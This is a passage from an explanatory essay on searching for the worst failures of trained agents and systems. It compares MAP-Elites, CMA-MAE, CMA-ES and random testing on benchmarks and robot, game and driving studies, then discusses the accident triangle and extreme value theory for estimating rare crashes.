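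of the best possible value. Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 if the returns never increase. The guarantee is then about 63%, the best that any algorithm with a polynomial running time can offer. On average, the search needs a number of evaluations that grows no faster than $n^2(\log n + k)$. For the (µ+1)-EA there are cases in which the average number of evaluations needed to get much beyond half the best value grows exponentially with $n$.

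Placing traffic cameras can illustrate one such case. A road connects each of 110 northern towns with each of 190 southern towns, making 20,900 roads. A camera watches all the roads into one town, and the planner has 110 cameras. Putting one in every northern town covers every road, while putting all 110 in southern towns covers only 110 × 110 = 12,100. Moving one camera north from the southern plan adds the roads to the 80 southern towns that have no camera, but loses the roads between the town it left and the 109 northern towns still without one, so the total falls by 29. The total rises only if the planner moves more than 30 cameras at once, which a random change to the plan will almost never do.

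MAP-Elites can avoid this trap because it stores the best plan it has found for each number of cameras. A camera in the north covers 190 roads and one in the south covers 110, so the best one-camera plan puts it in the north. Adding another northern camera gives the best two-camera plan, and so on up to 110 cameras. The early plans cover very few roads, so the (µ+1)-EA would discard them as the worst in its population.

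The other class is set cover, in which the task is to cover every item on a list at the lowest cost. Suppose a customer needs 20 parts. A kit with all of them costs $2^{21}$ dollars, or about 2.1 million, while each part costs 1 dollar separately. A customer who has ordered the kit can reach the 20-dollar order only by dropping the kit and adding all 20 parts in the same step, because every order in between is either incomplete or more expensive. MAP-Elites stores the cheapest order for each number of parts, so it can build the 20-dollar order one part at a time. On any set cover problem, it gets within a factor of $\ln m + 1$ of the lowest cost, where $m$ is the number of items to cover. That factor is about 4 for 20 parts.

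### Why the proof does not settle failure search

The archive works in both problems because the measure arranges solutions in steps toward the goal. A good plan with 110 cameras contains a good plan with 109, so Qian and colleagues could choose such a measure. A tester seldom knows enough about the worst failure to do the same. In the parked van example, the van's position would work as a measure, but the car's color would not.

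The exponential figure for the (µ+1)-EA is also an average that depends on an extremely unlucky start. The proof considers the case in which one of the first random plans lies in the trap, all the others use too many cameras, and the algorithm then copies the trapped plan unchanged many times in a row, filling the population. With 300 towns, the chance of this is less than 1 in $10^{250}$. Escaping from the trap takes so long that, for large enough problems, even such a tiny chance makes the average enormous. In the camera example, however, the proof's lower bound exceeds one evaluation only with more than 200 million towns. The algorithm may still get trapped in much smaller problems, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The (µ+1)-EA in the proof also never restarts, whereas a tester would restart a search that had stopped improving.

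The proven bound for MAP-Elites is far above a normal test budget. With 300 towns and 110 cameras, the proof gives an average of at most about 28.5 million evaluations. This bound is loose because it counts only one correct town for each new camera. Counting any northern town without a camera lowers it to about 3 million, still 300 times the joystick test's budget of 10,000 runs. The proof also assumes exact evaluations, while many simulators return a different severity each time.

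The theorems show that having solutions compete only within their own cells can help a search reach a higher peak, even without a better way of changing solutions. They do not show how often the landscape of an agent's failures has the structure needed for this benefit.

### What breadth costs on a smooth slope

The proof also shows how breadth can slow a search. MAP-Elites is equally likely to select any stored plan, so with 301 cells it may work on the right plan only once in 301 tries. If there were no trap, a search that kept only its best plan would improve it on every try. Despite their results in the mazes, Feiden and Garcke write that quality diversity algorithms are typically less efficient and generally reach lower peaks with the same resources.

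The sphere is a simple test problem in which a solution is a list of numbers and the score falls smoothly in every direction from a single peak of 100. In *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) ran four versions of CMA-MAE on it with 100 numbers and 2 million evaluations. Three filled between 64% and 66% of the grid and reached scores of about 99, while the fourth filled 1% and reached 100. The search that explored least therefore scored highest, though a tester would hardly notice a difference of one point.

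The gap can be much larger when a solution has more numbers. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) gave each method 5.4 million evaluations on problems whose solutions had 1,000 numbers. On the sphere problem, MAP-Elites reached 90, while CMA-ME, which uses the adaptive cloud of CMA-ES, reached 100. On a problem about positioning a robot arm with 1,000 joints, MAP-Elites reached 40 and CMA-ME reached 99. Both methods keep an archive, so the difference comes from how they improve solutions. MAP-Elites uses random perturbations that don't adapt to the slope, and a tester with 10,000 runs has only 1/540 as many evaluations to make up for that.

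### Tuning the balance with CMA-MAE

In CMA-MAE, the archive learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast a cell's threshold rises, and so how long the search keeps climbing there before it moves on. If a threshold starts at zero and the search keeps finding scenarios of severity $C$ in the same cell, the improvement over the threshold after $k$ earlier finds is

$$C\,(1-\alpha)^k.$$

For four candidates of severity 10 in one cell, the search records these improvements:

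| Candidate | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1.25 | 0 |

Suppose a neighboring cell that the search has not yet entered contains scenarios of severity 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the neighbor becomes more attractive after one find. With $\alpha = 0.5$ this takes two finds, and with $\alpha = 0.01$, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis used in most of their experiments, it takes 92. With $\alpha = 0$ it never happens, so the search stays with the highest severity it has found.

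Millions of evaluations are enough for those 92 finds per cell, but 10,000 runs are enough for only about 109 cells. A tester who copies $\alpha = 0.01$ from a benchmark to a small test may therefore unintentionally run something close to a deep search. The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the grid. If the tester splits each cell into four, each new cell gets only about a quarter of the visits, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis show that $\alpha$ should then rise from 0.01 to 0.0394 to keep the same balance.

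They compared CMA-MAE with CMA-ME and MAP-Elites on several problems. One of them, Rastrigin, is a version of the sphere function with many small false peaks. In the image problem, the goal is to find pictures of a particular celebrity that vary in apparent age and hair length. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the QD-score here is divided by the number of cells.

| Problem | Score | MAP-Elites | CMA-ME | CMA-MAE |
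|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 100 numbers | QD-score | 41.6 | 36.5 | 64.9 |
| | Highest | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Rastrigin, 100 numbers | QD-score | 31.4 | 38.0 | 52.7 |
| | Highest | 82.2 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Robot arm, 100 joints | QD-score | 71.4 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| | Highest | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Celebrity images | QD-score | 12.9 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| | Highest | 71.4 | 74.1 | 73.5 |

On every problem, CMA-MAE has the best QD-score and CMA-ME has the highest peak. The peaks differ by at most 1.7 points, so CMA-MAE gets much better coverage with only a slightly lower peak. CMA-ME corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, the setting that is supposed to favor exploration most, so lowering $\alpha$ doesn't reliably raise the peak.

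On Rastrigin, MAP-Elites finished 15 points behind CMA-ME, although by the stepping-stone argument its large collection of starting points should have helped with so many false peaks. Those false peaks are small and sit on one large hill, so a cloud of samples wider than a false peak can still follow the slope of the hill. Breadth helps only when the slope leads the search the wrong way over a longer distance, as it does with the parked van. A mixed version of CMA-ME, in which 7 of 15 parallel searches optimized only the score, reached a slightly higher best score of 98.2, but its QD-score fell to 34.9.

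The highest scores across different values of $\alpha$ come from experiments on four simulated walking robots. Tjanaka and colleagues searched for neural networks of about 20,000 parameters that made each robot walk forward quickly, and used the share of time each foot touched the ground as the measures. Each search had 1 million evaluations. They then retested each stored network for 10 episodes and averaged its scores, which removed most of the lucky scores.

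| $\alpha$ | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure optimization) | 3,002 | 2,106 | 1,178 | 1,020 |
| 0.001 | 2,199 | 2,318 | 2,884 | 1,258 |
| 0.01 | 1,915 | 2,261 | 2,671 | 1,319 |
| 0.1 | 2,285 | 2,413 | 2,697 | 1,277 |
| 1 (full exploration) | 2,132 | 2,465 | 1,964 | 853 |

Pure optimization reached the highest peak on the Ant by a wide margin. On the other three robots it did worse than every setting between 0 and 1, and on the Hopper it reached less than half the score of the best setting. These results are good evidence that some breadth can raise the peak, even when only the peak matters. They also show that finding the best setting required trying several.

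The pure optimizer in this comparison was a simplified form of CMA-ES that adjusts each parameter separately. Using a stronger optimizer can matter more than the choice of $\alpha$. PGA-ME, an archive method that adds gradient steps from reinforcement learning, reached 2,685 on the Walker, about twice the best score in the table. On the Ant, its best score was 2,712, compared with 2,199 for CMA-MAE with $\alpha = 0.001$, but its QD-score was lower. All these searches looked for good controllers rather than failures, and failure landscapes may differ. Large parts of them are probably flat, because a trained agent handles most scenarios.

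### Restarts and screening with 10,000 runs

Random restarts help a deep search only if one of them falls in the basin around the worst failure, meaning the set of starting points from which a climb ends there. If a basin covers a share $b$ of the scenario space, the chance that at least one of $r$ random restarts begins inside it is

$$1 - (1-b)^r.$$

With a budget of 10,000 runs and 500 runs per climb, the tester has 20 restarts and a 33% chance of finding a basin that covers 2% of the space. For a basin covering 0.01%, the chance is only 0.2%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 restarts, or 15 million runs.

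The tester can instead spend half the budget on screening. The first 5,000 runs, chosen at random, have a 39% chance of touching the small basin, and the other 5,000 are enough for ten climbs from scenarios the tester selects. If the scenario in the small basin would rank among the ten most severe, the tester will follow it up, so the chance of climbing from the right place is also 39%. If it looks like any other mild scenario and the tester picks ten at random, that chance is 0.1%, half the chance with 20 plain restarts. A deceptive landscape tends to produce the second case. In the van example, the random run that touches the basin may have a fully hidden pedestrian who steps out so early that the car can still stop, which gives it a severity of zero, like thousands of other runs.

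An archive gives the tester another reason to follow up such a scenario, because it is the worst of its kind. Suppose the tester sorts the 5,000 runs into 25 cells and climbs from the worst scenario in each of ten cells chosen at random. If the scenario from the small basin is the most severe in its cell, the overall chance of climbing from it is 39% × 10/25, or about 16%. With 1,000 filled cells, the chance falls to 0.4%, because ten climbs reach only 1% of the cells.

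Leaving the second half of the budget to MAP-Elites has the same problem. Suppose the climb to the peak takes 20 improvements and one attempt in five succeeds. A deep search that starts in the right place needs about 100 runs. MAP-Elites with 1,000 filled cells selects the right cell about once in 1,000 runs, so it needs about 100,000. With 25 filled cells it needs about 2,500, which fits within the remaining 5,000. But a grid with so few cells has larger ones, so the mild scenario is more likely to share its cell with something worse. If the grid doesn't separate scenarios by the position of the van, the hidden pedestrian shares a cell with the 15 km/h crash, and the archive discards the only scenario from which a climb would have reached 50 km/h.

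## Comparisons at equal budget on robots, games and control tasks

Four studies have compared methods at equal budget on the failures of actual systems, unlike the parked van example, which was made up, and the CMA-MAE benchmarks, which tested searches for good solutions. The systems were a robot arm, three simple games, a thermostat, a mobile robot, two driving systems and an image classifier. Only one of the four studies compares the most severe scenario each method found. In that study, a search for severity alone did about 10% better on one system than a search for both severity and variety, and the two searches were practically tied on the other two systems.

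### Steering a robot arm

In the joystick test, Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with CMA-ES and random testing on three grids. Two grids used the two-bottle task, and the third used a three-bottle version. Each method ran five trials per grid, with 10,000 scenarios per trial.

| Measures | Score | MAP-Elites | CMA-ES | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and user rationality, 2 bottles | Coverage | 62.8% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
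| | QD-score | 10,128 | 4,540 | 3,464 |
| | Average severity | 6.4 s | 7.3 s | 6.2 s |
| Bottle distance and path deviation, 2 bottles | Coverage | 63.0% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| | QD-score | 11,216 | 7,422 | 7,782 |
| | Average severity | 7.1 s | 7.6 s | 6.4 s |
| Bottle distance and path deviation, 3 bottles | Coverage | 57.4% | 34.5% | 41.9% |
| | QD-score | 11,204 | 7,265 | 7,586 |
| | Average severity | 7.8 s | 8.4 s | 7.2 s |

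(The study does not give the average severity of the filled cells. It follows from dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells.)

MAP-Elites had the best coverage and QD-score on every grid, each time by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that a tester who wants a full map should prefer it to CMA-ES or random testing. To give CMA-ES a fair chance to explore, the researchers used a version that restarts with twice as many scenarios per round, and they started it with a wide spread of scenarios. It still filled fewer cells than random testing on two of the three grids.

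CMA-ES has the highest average severity per filled cell on all three grids, so ranking by that average instead of the total changes the winner. But the average favors a deep search, which can stay among severe scenarios and leave the mild cells empty. For example, a search that filled only one cell, with a timeout, would average 10 seconds, the maximum.

The study doesn't report the maximum severity for any method. It would probably have been the same for all of them, because severity was capped at 10 seconds and averages of 6 to 8 seconds suggest that every method found timeouts. The study also doesn't show whether CMA-ES missed the surprising failure with one bottle behind the other, because the researchers replayed scenarios only from the MAP-Elites archives, which they chose for their better scores.

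With 2,500 cells and 10,000 runs, a separate deep search in each cell would get four runs, less than a single round of CMA-ES. Fontaine and Nikolaidis cite earlier studies in which variants of MAP-Elites beat separate CMA-ES searches with the same total number of evaluations.

### Three simple games

Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests per game and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The games were Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker (the two-legged robot) and Taxi, in which the agent drives across a grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The agent fails in Taxi if it hits a wall or attempts an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't in the taxi.

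The experiment compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with MDPFuzz, an existing tool for testing learned agents. MDPFuzz alters earlier scenarios and keeps those that lead the agent through unfamiliar sequences of states. It looks for failures and new states rather than the worst case, so the experiment included no deep search. The table shows how many more or fewer failing scenarios each method found than random testing did.

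| Game | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three games. Novelty search did better than MAP-Elites on Bipedal Walker but worse than random testing on Taxi, so looking for variety alone can waste tests. MDPFuzz may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Its developers had studied them for several applications, including Bipedal Walker, the only game where it beat random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suspect its settings were wrong for Lunar Lander.

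The large lead on Lunar Lander is less impressive than it looks. Each scenario consists of two numbers describing the initial push on the spacecraft, and any two different failing pushes count as separate failures. A search that has found one failure can therefore often find another by changing the push slightly. With 5,000 tests, a tester could also have mapped the whole game without a search by trying an evenly spaced grid of 70 × 70 pushes.

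The researchers also measured how far apart the failing runs ended, using the average distance from each end state to its three nearest neighbors. This score has the opposite bias, because it falls when a method finds more failures. If end states are scattered over a flat area, three times as many of them will lie about 42% closer together, with no loss of variety. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing. The researchers attributed the smaller distances between its end states to repeated crashes into the same edge, but they may come partly from the larger number of failures.

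On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but their end states were up to 50% farther apart than those from random testing. By the same reasoning, finding 27% fewer failures would account for a difference of about 17%, so much of the extra variety was probably real. A tester who wanted varied end states would therefore rank MDPFuzz near the top on this game.

The study reports only the number of failures and two kinds of variety. It could also have reported the lowest total reward each method reached, since MAP-Elites searched for the lowest total reward.

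### Adding variety as a second goal

*A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) did compare the highest severity. Its tool, AmbieGen, generates temperature schedules for a smart thermostat, rooms full of walls for a mobile robot, and winding roads for a car that steers itself along a lane.

One version of the tool searched only for severe scenarios, using a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the best scenarios found so far. The other used NSGA-II, a multi-objective algorithm, to search for scenarios that were both severe and different from a reference scenario. NSGA-II favors the Pareto front, the scenarios that no other scenario beats on both goals at once. This version searches more broadly than one that looks for severity alone, but it has no grid to fill.

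Both versions and random search each had 20,000 evaluations for the robot and 100,000 for the car. The table gives the highest severity each method found, averaged over 30 repetitions.

| System | Severity | Random | Severity only | Severity and variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Deviation from the expected temperature | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mobile robot | Length of the route in meters | 158.9 | 278.2 | 251.6 |
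| Car | Deviation from the lane's center | 9 | 16 | 17 |

For the robot, the search for severity alone found routes about 10% longer, a statistically significant difference. For the car, the search with two goals was slightly ahead, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.0501). On the thermostat, the search for severity alone improved faster at first, but the search with two goals caught up, so a smaller budget might have favored the search for severity alone.

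The search with two goals also found more varied scenarios on all three systems, which is why Humeniuk and colleagues recommend it. Their results suggest that a tester can add some variety with little or no loss of severity. The small differences between CMA-ME and CMA-MAE on the benchmark problems suggest the same.

But these severities came from simplified models of the robot and the car, because a run in the full simulator can take several minutes. At three minutes each, 100,000 runs would take about seven months. For the robot, the simplified model computed a route with every wall known in advance, and severity was the length of that route. A longer route has more turns and more chances for a collision, but it doesn't necessarily lead to one.

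The researchers then ran scenarios in the full simulators, giving each method two hours. For the robot, the search with two goals produced an average of 9 failures and random search produced 2. For the car, the search with two goals and Frenetic, the best tool in an earlier competition, each produced 14, and random search produced 8. The researchers did not include the search for severity alone in these runs, so the study can't show whether its longer routes would have led to more collisions or worse ones.

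AmbieGen's lead over random search on the car also depends on how each method chose scenarios for the full simulator. After about 5,100 evaluations of the simplified model, AmbieGen sent its whole Pareto front, about seven scenarios, to the full simulator, while random search sent only its best one. In two hours, AmbieGen ran about 138 valid roads and random search about 65. The car failed on about 10% of AmbieGen's roads and about 12% of those from random search, so AmbieGen found more failures only because it ran more roads. This is still an advantage for a tester with two hours, but random search could have reduced it by sending its seven best roads.

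### Finding the whole failure region

A multi-objective search may find very severe scenarios and still miss most of the conditions under which a system fails. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) examined this in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, using an industrial automated parking system and a handwritten-digit recognizer. In the parking test, a pedestrian crosses the car's path, and each scenario sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. The search had two goals: to bring the car as close as possible to the pedestrian and to maximize the car's speed at that moment.

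To find out where the failures were, the researchers tried 25 values of each number in every combination. These 15,625 runs took about 43 hours. The scenarios that failed made up the reference set $Z$. For each method, the researchers then measured the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure in the set $A$ that the method had found:

$$\text{CID}(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \min_{x \in A} \lVert z - x \rVert$$

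CID stands for coverage inverted distance, and lower values are better. In an illustration with two separate failure regions, a test set with many failures in one region and none in the other scores 0.237. A set with a few failures in each region scores 0.163, and one with failures well spread over both scores 0.084. A method can therefore improve its score more by reaching a new region than by finding more failures in one it has already reached.

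The researchers compared NSGA-II and a particle-swarm method with random testing, using 2,000 runs for the parking system and 1,000 for the digits. They repeated each test ten times and used three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. Random testing covered the digit failures better than NSGA-II under all three definitions. For the parking system, random testing did better than NSGA-II under the loosest definition and about equally well under the other two. The swarm method did better than NSGA-II but no better than random testing.

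They also gave NSGA-II an extra goal, moving away from scenarios it had already found, and had it replace its weakest scenarios with random ones. On average, these changes closed about half the gap to random testing, but NSGA-II still did not overtake it.

Sorokin and colleagues explain the result geometrically. With two goals, the failures usually fill an area on a plot of distance against speed, while the best trade-offs form a line along its edge. As the search improves, its scenarios gather near the line and leave the rest of the area thinly covered. Adding goals doesn't help, because with $m$ goals the best trade-offs form a set of at most $m - 1$ dimensions, while the failure region has $m$.

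This is evidence against using a Pareto-based search to map failures, but not against broad search in general. The study left out methods such as MAP-Elites, which keep scenarios by cell rather than by Pareto front. Random testing also has an unusual advantage when a scenario has only three numbers, because 2,000 runs on an even grid would cover 12 or 13 values of each. In the joystick test, where a scenario had nine numbers, 10,000 runs would cover fewer than three values of each.

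### How the choice of score decides the winner

| Study | Budget per search | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis | 10,000 scenarios | Coverage and QD-score | MAP-Elites |
| | | Average severity of filled cells | CMA-ES |
| Mazouni and colleagues | 5,000 tests | Number of failing scenarios | MAP-Elites on two games, novelty search on one |
| | | Distance between failing end states | No method on all three games |
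| Humeniuk and colleagues | 20,000 evaluations (robot), 100,000 (car) | Highest severity | Severity only for the robot, a tie for the car |
| | | Variety of the best scenarios | Severity and variety |
| Sorokin and colleagues | 2,000 runs (parking), 1,000 (digits) | Distance to known failures | Random testing, or a tie |

In most rows, the winner is the method whose objective is closest to the score. For instance, QD-score adds up the severities in the same grid that MAP-Elites is designed to fill, while CMA-ES doesn't use the grid at all. These comparisons can't show which method a tester should use for a different goal, but they can show when a method does poorly at what it was designed for. MDPFuzz is designed to find failures, yet on Taxi it found fewer than random testing did.

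Random testing shows the effect most clearly. It did badly in the joystick test, where coverage meant filling a grid of measures, because random scenarios cluster in a few parts of that grid. It did well in the parking test, where coverage was measured against reference failures from an evenly spaced grid of the scenario parameters, a space that random testing also samples evenly.

*TESTNAV* (2026), a newer comparison of robustness-testing methods, also scores methods on what its own search is designed to find. The search looks for the best trade-offs between making a system perform badly and keeping the disturbed input faithful to the original. The score is the share of those trade-offs that a method recovers as it uses its budget. On a test with many such trade-offs, the search scored 0.704, compared with 0.557 for a greedy climb and 0.510 for random search. The greedy climb optimized a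 single combined score, so it was not designed to collect the whole set of trade-offs. These results don't show which method is best at finding the single worst disturbance.

The choice of measures can reverse the ranking of two methods even when it has no effect on the search. In the joystick test with two bottles, neither CMA-ES nor random testing used the measures to choose scenarios, so changing a measure changed only the grid used for scoring. CMA-ES had the higher coverage and QD-score when user rationality was one of the measures, but random testing scored higher on both when path deviation replaced it.

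MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score on both grids, but its lead also depended on the measures. Its score was 2.2 times that of the next best method with rationality and 1.4 times with path deviation. The choice of measures mattered even more for novelty search. On Bipedal Walker, it found far more failures than random testing with one pair of measures and fewer with another.

Different definitions of variety can also produce conflicting results between studies. Sorokin and colleagues cite a driving study in which a genetic algorithm produced more varied tests than random search, and a lane-keeping study that found the opposite for NSGA-II. The driving study measured the average distance between failing scenarios, while the lane-keeping study used Jaccard similarity, which measures how much the features of two scenarios overlap. The studies also tested different systems, which may explain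 part of the conflict.

Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, used QD-score to test whether an archive search improves when it favors starting points whose offspring seem likely to stay in the archive. On a simulated arm and two walking or running tasks, a moderate preference did no better than choosing uniformly, and a strong one lowered the QD-score. This supports choosing starting points uniformly, as MAP-Elites does, for a tester who wants a map of failures. The experiment did not test a preference for severity, so it does not show whether concentrating on the most severe cells would reach a worse failure.

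### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a strong deep search with a strong archive search on the same agent and reports the worst failure each one found. The joystick test included both kinds of search but didn't report the worst failure from each. AmbieGen's comparison did report worst failures, but it had no archive search. Dawson and Fan's comparison included gradient descent but also lacked an archive search, and MADRID's had no deep search. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), quality-diversity studies report the best score along with coverage and QD-score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis could have done the same with almost no extra work, as could Mazouni and colleagues, because their programs had already recorded the severity of every scenario.

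A useful experiment would give the same budget to CMA-ES with restarts, an archive method such as CMA-MAE, and random testing. It would need a severity score that keeps rising as the harm gets worse. The joystick test could not separate one timeout from another, and the same problem arises whenever severity is measured as a failure rate. For example, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for surroundings in which robots that follow written instructions fail. It uses CMA-ES to improve an archive and adds up the highest failure rate in each cell. This combines deep and broad search, but no failure rate can exceed 100%. If the robot always drops a cup in one room and always hits a person in another, both rooms get the same score.

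The researchers would also have to know whether every method had missed a worse failure. They could plant one, for instance by making a driving agent ignore any pedestrian who steps out after being completely hidden behind a van. Whoever chooses the measures for the archive shouldn't know about the flaw, because a grid with a cell for fully hidden pedestrians would direct the search toward it. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the experiment should also include agents with natural failures. For a small scenario space, an exhaustive grid like the one in the parking test could locate those natural failures.

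Comparing methods at a single budget is not enough, because their ranking can change as the search continues. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites and novelty search pulled ahead of random testing in the number of failing cells only after about 2,000 tests, so a tester with 1,000 tests would have seen little benefit. The survey distinguishes between comparing scores at a fixed budget and comparing the effort needed to reach a fixed target. For the worst case, the second comparison would show how many runs each method needed to reach a given severity, and how often it failed to reach it.

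Five trials per method, as in the joystick test, would be too few. Each trial shows only whether the search found the planted catastrophe, so with five trials each, two methods must differ by at least four successes for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One success for the archive search and four for the deep search would not be significant. With 30 trials each, as in the AmbieGen study, 9 successes against 18 would be. If each trial has 10,000 runs, three methods with 30 trials each need 900,000 runs for every agent. The joystick simulator took 20 minutes per trial on 100 threads, and at that speed the runs would take about 30 hours. In a simulator that needs three minutes per run, they would take almost 19 days on 100 threads.

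## Whether moderate failures warn of catastrophic ones

A tester who never finds the worst failure may still find hundreds of moderate ones. Knowing about them helps guard against a catastrophe only if moderate and catastrophic failures are linked.

Moderate and catastrophic failures may share a cause. Suppose a driving agent always brakes half a second late when a pedestrian steps into the road. At 10 km/h the car bumps the pedestrian's leg, and at 50 km/h it kills the pedestrian. A tester who has found only the bump has still found the fault, and fixing that fault also prevents the death.

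Moderate and catastrophic failures can also lie in the tail of the same statistical distribution. A wet road, a late detection and a pedestrian in dark clothes each add a little to the car's stopping distance. When more of them coincide, the outcome is worse but rarer. A tester who has measured many close calls can estimate how often the car will hit someone, even though there may be no single fault to repair.

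Moderate failures may also have no link to a catastrophic one, because the catastrophe comes from a mechanism that plays no part in them. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack seems to be an example, since years of ordinary play did not reveal it.

### The accident triangle

Safety engineers have argued over the same question since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published what is now known as the accident triangle. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would also prevent major ones. An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) quotes a strong version of this view, that fatalities "cannot occur without a foundation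 of less severe incidents."

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates the theory's claim that minor and major accidents occur in a triangular ratio from its claim that they have similar causes. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are no longer available. The claim about causes matters more to a tester, because a triangle appears wherever mild events are more common than severe ones, even if the two are unrelated. In an office building, for example, paper cuts outnumber fatal falls, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent falls.

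In The Safety Mag, Krause discusses a study by the safety consultancy BST and compares two workers with the same bruise. One fell off a railcar and the other bumped into someone in a hallway. Their injury records look identical, but only the fall could easily have been fatal.

Yorio and Moore tested whether less severe accidents predict deaths at the same workplace. Using records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, they compared each mine's accidents in one year with whether anyone died there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional near miss (a reportable event without an injury) multiplied them by 1.08. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of accident, these figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02. Injuries of intermediate severity no longer had a significant effect.

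Much of the original link came from size, because a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. Before a year with a death, mines had about ten times as many injuries that caused missed workdays as other mines did, but only about twice as many per hour worked. Their average rate of near misses per hour was almost seven times as high. About three quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore point out could easily have killed someone. Part of the difference in near misses may reflect the dangers of underground mining, since nearly half of the mines dug sand and gravel, usually in open pits where there is no roof that could fall.

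Studies disagree on whether accidents of different severity have the same causes. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) examined 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal ones differed from the others in both the type of accident and the factors behind it. Since all 99 were serious, the study can't show how fatal accidents compare with minor ones, but it shows that causes can differ even between accidents of similar severity. Yorio and Moore, however, cite a study of British railways that found the same causes at low and high severity.

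Critics also point to national trends. According to ISHN's *Accidents just happen*, minor injuries in the United States fell for a decade while serious and fatal injuries stayed level or rose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that minor and serious injuries fall in proportion, though it doesn't rule out a link for particular kinds of accident. Marriott, in *Triangular fallacy*, argues that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, and that focusing on minor ones draws attention away from fatal ones.

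The mining data support the narrower conclusion that a moderate failure is a useful warning if a small change in circumstances would have made it catastrophic, as when a roof falls where nobody is standing. A tester who sorts failures only by the harm they caused would group the railcar with the hallway.

### Extreme value theory

Accident counts leave out how close each near miss came to disaster, but extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses this information. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from perhaps 50 years of river records, and testers can use it to estimate the chance of a crash that never occurred in their runs.

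*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes the two standard methods. For the block maxima method, the tester divides the runs into equal blocks, such as 100 blocks of 100 runs, and keeps the highest severity in each. Under fairly general conditions, these maxima roughly follow a single family of curves, whatever the distribution of the individual runs. The central limit theorem makes a similar promise about averages. The probability that a block's maximum stays below $x$ is

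$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location of the curve, $\sigma$ its spread and $\xi$ the shape of its tail. Severity has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative, and extreme severities are relatively common if it is positive. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma})$, whose tail shrinks exponentially.

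The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every run whose severity $X$ exceeds a high threshold $u$. The chance that such a run exceeds the threshold by more than $y$ is approximately

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ at $\xi = 0$. The scale $\sigma$ here differs from the one for block maxima.

Traffic researchers often apply this to time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) reverses its sign, so that higher values are worse and a crash has the value zero. Suppose that none of 10,000 random runs ends in a crash, but that in 200 of them the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds. On average it drops 0.2 seconds below. With $\xi = 0$, the estimated crash probability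 is

$$0.02 \times e^{-1.5/0.2} \approx 0.000011,$$

or about 1 in 90,000. By the rule for random testing, the tester would need about 270,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such crash.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the tail. With the same 200 near misses and the same average of 0.2 seconds, other values of $\xi$ give very different answers:

| $\xi$ | Estimated crash probability |
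|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| 0 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 21,000 |

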